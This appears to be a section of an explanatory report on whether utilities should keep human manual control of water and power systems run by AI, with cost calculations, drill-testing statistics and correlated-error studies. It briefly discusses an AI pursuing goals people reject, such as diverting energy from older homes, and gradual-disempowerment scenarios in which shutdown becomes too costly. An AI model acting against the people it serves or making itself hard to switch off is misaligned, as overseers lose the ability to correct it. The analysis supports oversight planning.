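If an inspector plants 20 bad setpoints in a simulator and the operator catches 16, the detection rate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 percent. The operator could be catching nearly all bad setpoints or only slightly more than half. With 100 bad setpoints and 80 catches, the interval narrows to between 71 and 87 percent.

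Realistic conditions make the test much slower. An AI that acts every 15 minutes makes 32 changes in an eight-hour shift. If 20 of them are wrong, the operator will soon expect trouble. If only one change in 1,000 is wrong, as in the earlier example, 20 errors take about seven months to appear. An inspector could spread a few planted errors over many shifts and combine several operators' results, but would then learn less about each operator.

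Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such studies need a lot of money and expertise, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them. If every software update requires a new test, monthly updates would mean 12 tests a year. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the answers are unclear.

Results are easier to check in infrastructure than in hiring or credit scoring, where people disagree about what a fair decision is. An inspector can usually establish whether the pressure stayed within its limits and how long the crew took to restore it. Vendors and utilities could also share the cost of testing. A vendor could pay for one large study of whether operators notice errors on its screens, since a single drill would not show how often they miss a subtle one. Each utility could then run a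 timed drill with its own staff and pumps to find local problems the study would not reveal, such as a seized valve at a particular station.

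## Is manual capability worth its cost when the AI performs better?

For many utilities, the best choice is probably a limited manual capability, with enough trained people and simple equipment to keep an essential service going without the AI. Paying for staff who can do everything the AI does is harder to justify, and no staff could run the fastest processes by hand. Whether manual capability is worth its cost at a particular plant depends heavily on how likely a long AI outage is, and nobody has good data on that.

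### What manual capability protects against

An AI can do better than people on average and still be riskier for a region, because one fault can affect every copy of it at once. Suppose ten towns run their waterworks by hand, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a serious failure each year. They all switch to the same AI, which has a 1 percent chance each year of failing in all ten at once and otherwise works perfectly. The average number of failures halves, from 0.2 to 0.1 a year. But the chance that three or more towns fail in the same year rises from less than 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If all ten fail together, none can send water tankers to the others.

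The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed a similar problem in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they found that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it but leave society worse off than independent judges who make more random errors would.

A utility may also have to switch off a working AI to protect itself from a cyberattack. In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare infrastructure owners to disconnect from outside networks during a conflict, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* explains that owners should assume outside connections are unreliable and attackers already have some access to their operational technology (OT). TechInformed's *CISA tells critical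 infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that they should plan to operate safely in isolation for weeks to months. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) calls physical isolation the most effective protection for vital OT and says it is likely to trigger manual processes.

A utility whose AI runs in a vendor's cloud would lose the AI as soon as the utility followed this advice. It would also lose the AI if the vendor went bankrupt or withdrew the licence.

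RAND warns that an AI could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster poorly represented in its training data. Operators would not necessarily do better, since they may never have seen such a disaster either. But crews at different plants would probably make different mistakes, while copies of one model could all make the same mistake.

Manual capability also helps with accountability. If a reservoir runs dry, an engineer who has operated the pumps can judge whether the AI's decisions were reasonable. A utility with no such engineer might have to take the vendor's word for it.

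### The power to refuse

An AI can work as designed and still pursue a goal that people reject. RAND's example is an AI that diverts energy from older, less efficient homes to improve the grid's overall performance. If the grid company can run the grid without the AI, it can switch the AI off until the vendor changes the goal. Otherwise, the company can't credibly threaten to do this, because a blackout would hurt the same households.

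*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes a much broader view of this kind of dependence. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI takes over the work, these systems could gradually stop serving people's interests, even if no AI tries to seize power. People might then have too little influence to reverse the change.

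Kulveit and colleagues expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. A utility might stop training its control-room staff in manual operation three years before its new AI arrives. It would then need the AI even if the AI performed worse than expected.

GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, describes eight ways people could lose control permanently even if they knew how to build AI that always obeys a command to shut down. Two fit infrastructure well. Shutting down the AI may do too much harm because the backups can no longer do its job, or organisations that use their power to shut it down may lose out to competitors that never do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before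 they face it from AI alone. Such teams could win even if their work no longer reflects human values.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply that its author calls very rough, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that the scenario is convincing only if AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people did not intend, or if a small group of people gains most of the power. It argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. It also argues that people can deal with the problems as they emerge, when they will understand them better and have powerful AI to help.

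Waiting is a worse plan for a control room than this argument suggests, because the utility loses its ability to respond while it waits. By the time a grid company objects to its AI's priorities, its last manual operators may have retired. The point about aligned AI is more persuasive. A utility with good evidence that its AI has the right goals gives up much less by relying on it, though the utility still needs protection against outages.

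Another critic, David Manheim, points out in a comment on GideonF's post that people never had as much control as the argument assumes. Even a majority of citizens in a democracy cannot reliably make a company switch off a data centre. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out resistance, conflict and changes of mind that could slow or reverse it. New York's order that utilities report their use of AI could be an early example of such a response. But if the public turns against the AI in its waterworks and nobody can run the pumps without it, the public has few options.

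One town's pumps matter little to an argument about whole societies. The argument would be stronger if most of a country's power and water companies could no longer run without AI.

### The case for letting it go

Trained staff cost money every year, and in most years the AI would do their job better. Practising manual control can also mean giving up the AI's benefits for a while. RAND researchers modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe with AI adjusting the heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. The AI more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent, and switching it off for a drill that week would sacrifice those benefits.

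People also make mistakes, which sometimes turn a minor fault into a disaster, as at Three Mile Island. Kahn adds that putting a person in charge of a machine can increase the load on people already under stress, making accidents more likely. Manual control is impossible for the fastest processes. No crew could have stopped the voltage rise in Spain by hand, though crews were essential for restoring power afterwards.

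The Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam shows both the case for automation and the difficulty of doing without people. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres long, protect about 2 million people, and a conventional computer system decides when to close them. CGI, the company that built the system, says the Dutch government considered this safer because a person fails about once in every 1,000 decisions. That figure is too general to be convincing, since error rates depend on the task. It is also a tenth of the failure rate allowed by the barrier's current standard, which is one failure to close in 100 requests.

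People still have a role at the barrier. Vrancken, Van den Berg and Dos Santos Soares (2008), in *Human factors in system reliability*, concluded from the barrier's history that designers cannot exclude people from operating such systems or making decisions about them. Waasdorp (2025), in *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, explains how the official reliability calculation depends on human backup. Analysts list the combinations of faults that would keep the gates open, then assign a lower probability to a combination if staff have a suitable way to intervene.

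However, nobody has properly verified how reliably staff would carry out these interventions. Waasdorp estimates that this gap and two others, ageing parts and poorly understood events, could raise the estimated chance of failure tenfold or cut it by up to half. An estimate of 1 in 100 could therefore become anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 200. This range relies partly on expert judgement, but it shows how much can depend on a backup whose reliability has not been properly verified. Such a backup could be worse than none if it persuades an owner not to install a second motor.

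A human backup can also be too small to handle a surge in requests. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes send staff a request for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delays added to the congestion. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre, notes that some taxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to move them in a particular order.

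The confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so they could act more decisively, and promised better emergency planning. That may well be the right solution for taxis, which can pull over and park, but a waterworks can't stop supplying a city so easily.

### When does manual capability pay for itself?

Suppose manual capability costs a utility $2 million a year and cuts the loss from a long AI outage from $150 million to $20 million. If p is the chance of such an outage in a given year, the capability pays for itself on average when

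p × ($150 million − $20 million) > $2 million

The break-even point is 2/130, or about 1.5 percent a year. That is roughly one long outage every 65 years.

The figures are invented, and modest changes to them move the break-even point a long way.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---:|
| None | 1.5% |
| Drills also cost $0.5 million a year in lost output | 1.9% |
| The crew manages to take over only half the time | 3.1% |
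| The whole region fails at once, so the loss without manual operation is $300 million | 0.7% |

The probability of a long outage is even harder to estimate than the costs. If the true chance is 0.2 percent a year, the capability saves an average of $260,000 a year, which is less than it costs. If the chance is 5 percent, the capability saves $6.5 million a year. Operators cannot tell which figure is right from their own plant's history. After ten years without a long outage, the yearly chance could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. Ruling out a chance of 1.5 percent would take about 193 years without a long outage.

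Pooling one year of records from 193 plants would help only if the plants fail independently. If they all use the same vendor's model, the pooled records provide closer to one year of evidence about a fault that would affect them all. A major software update could also make the older records a poor guide to future failures.

The calculation leaves out deaths, accountability, the power to refuse the AI's goals and the risk of bankruptcy. A utility with $50 million in reserves might sensibly pay more than its average loss to avoid losing $150 million, just as people pay for house insurance. The calculation also leaves out the harm done by crews who take over from an AI that was right, which would count against manual capability.

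A utility that keeps its manual operators can still let them go next year if the AI proves reliable, but if it lets them go now, it cannot rebuild their skills in the week after another plant's AI fails. This is also a reason to reduce manual capability slowly, though not to pay for it indefinitely.

### Cheaper ways to keep the service going

A utility can keep partial manual capability. Suppose it spends $0.6 million a year on a crew that can maintain water pressure and disinfection but nothing else, and this cuts the loss from a long outage to $50 million. The crew pays for itself if the yearly chance of such an outage is at least 0.6 percent. Full manual capability would cost another $1.4 million a year and save only another $30 million per outage, so the upgrade pays for itself only if the yearly chance is above 4.7 percent. Between those two thresholds, the limited crew is the better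 financial choice.

Under CI Fortify, infrastructure owners identify the customers whose supply must not stop, such as military sites and lifeline services, and set a minimum level of service for them. A water utility would have to make these choices beforehand and check that its valves let it supply a hospital while cutting off a golf course.

A simple automatic backup, such as a fixed pumping schedule or a constant chlorine dose, is often the cheapest option, and for some processes it is the only one fast enough. It needs fewer skilled people, but someone still has to maintain it. Simple automation can also back up people. At the Eastern Scheldt barrier in the Netherlands, people decide whether to close the gates, with advice from a computer model. If the water reaches 3 metres above the Dutch reference level, all 62 gates close automatically.

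Utilities could also share a regional team of experts. Suppose ten utilities share one team, and each has a 2 percent chance a year of an outage lasting two weeks. If outages are independent, then when one utility needs the team, the chance that another needs it at the same time is only about 1.4 percent. But if all ten use the same AI and it fails everywhere, nine of them will have to wait. The team would need regular practice at each site to learn local details such as safe tank levels.

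A second AI from another company could take over if the first one crashed or its vendor went out of business, but it is less dependable as a check on the first one's decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. An alarm that sounds only when two AIs disagree would miss these shared mistakes. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

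*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be wrong by the same amount and in the same direction on every question. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models.

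For a utility, it matters more that two AIs make the same error than why they make it. If a rare kind of storm is hard for both AIs to handle, the second is a poor backup in that storm. However, these studies tested language models on questions, and controllers trained in different ways on different data might share fewer errors.

### Why a utility may spend too little

The utility that pays for manual capability gets only part of the benefit. Suppose only $30 million of the $130 million that manual operation saves in a long outage would have been the utility's own loss, and the rest would have fallen on customers, neighbouring towns and local businesses. The utility then needs a 6.7 percent yearly chance of such an outage to break even, compared with 1.5 percent when everyone's losses are counted. At a 3 percent chance, the capability saves an average of $3.9 million a year overall, well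 above its $2 million annual cost, but it saves the utility only $0.9 million.

This problem is especially severe in power grids because failures spread. If FirstEnergy had cut off some of its customers to contain the 2003 blackout, those customers would have suffered the outage, while most of the people who might have kept their power lived elsewhere.

Managers also have a career incentive to cut training. With a 1.5 percent yearly chance of a long outage, a manager who stays for five years has about a 93 percent chance of never seeing one. Cutting the training budget saves money every year, and the consequences will probably fall on a successor. Sharing a regional team does not remove this incentive, because each utility would benefit if the others paid for the team.

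Regulators can change these incentives. Most water utilities have no local competitor, so a regulator can let them recover the cost from customers without driving them out of business. For a utility with 200,000 households, $2 million a year comes to $10 per household. In the example with a 3 percent chance of an outage, the utility would break even if the people who benefit contributed $1.1 million a year. RAND recommends requiring power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system. If the reports named the model, regulators could also see how many companies depend on the same one.

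Kulveit and colleagues expect that rules requiring human oversight will mostly be stopgaps, because companies' incentive to evade them grows with the savings from AI. A regulator could make evasion harder by paying the contribution only after the utility's crew has run the plant without the AI in a drill that an inspector times.
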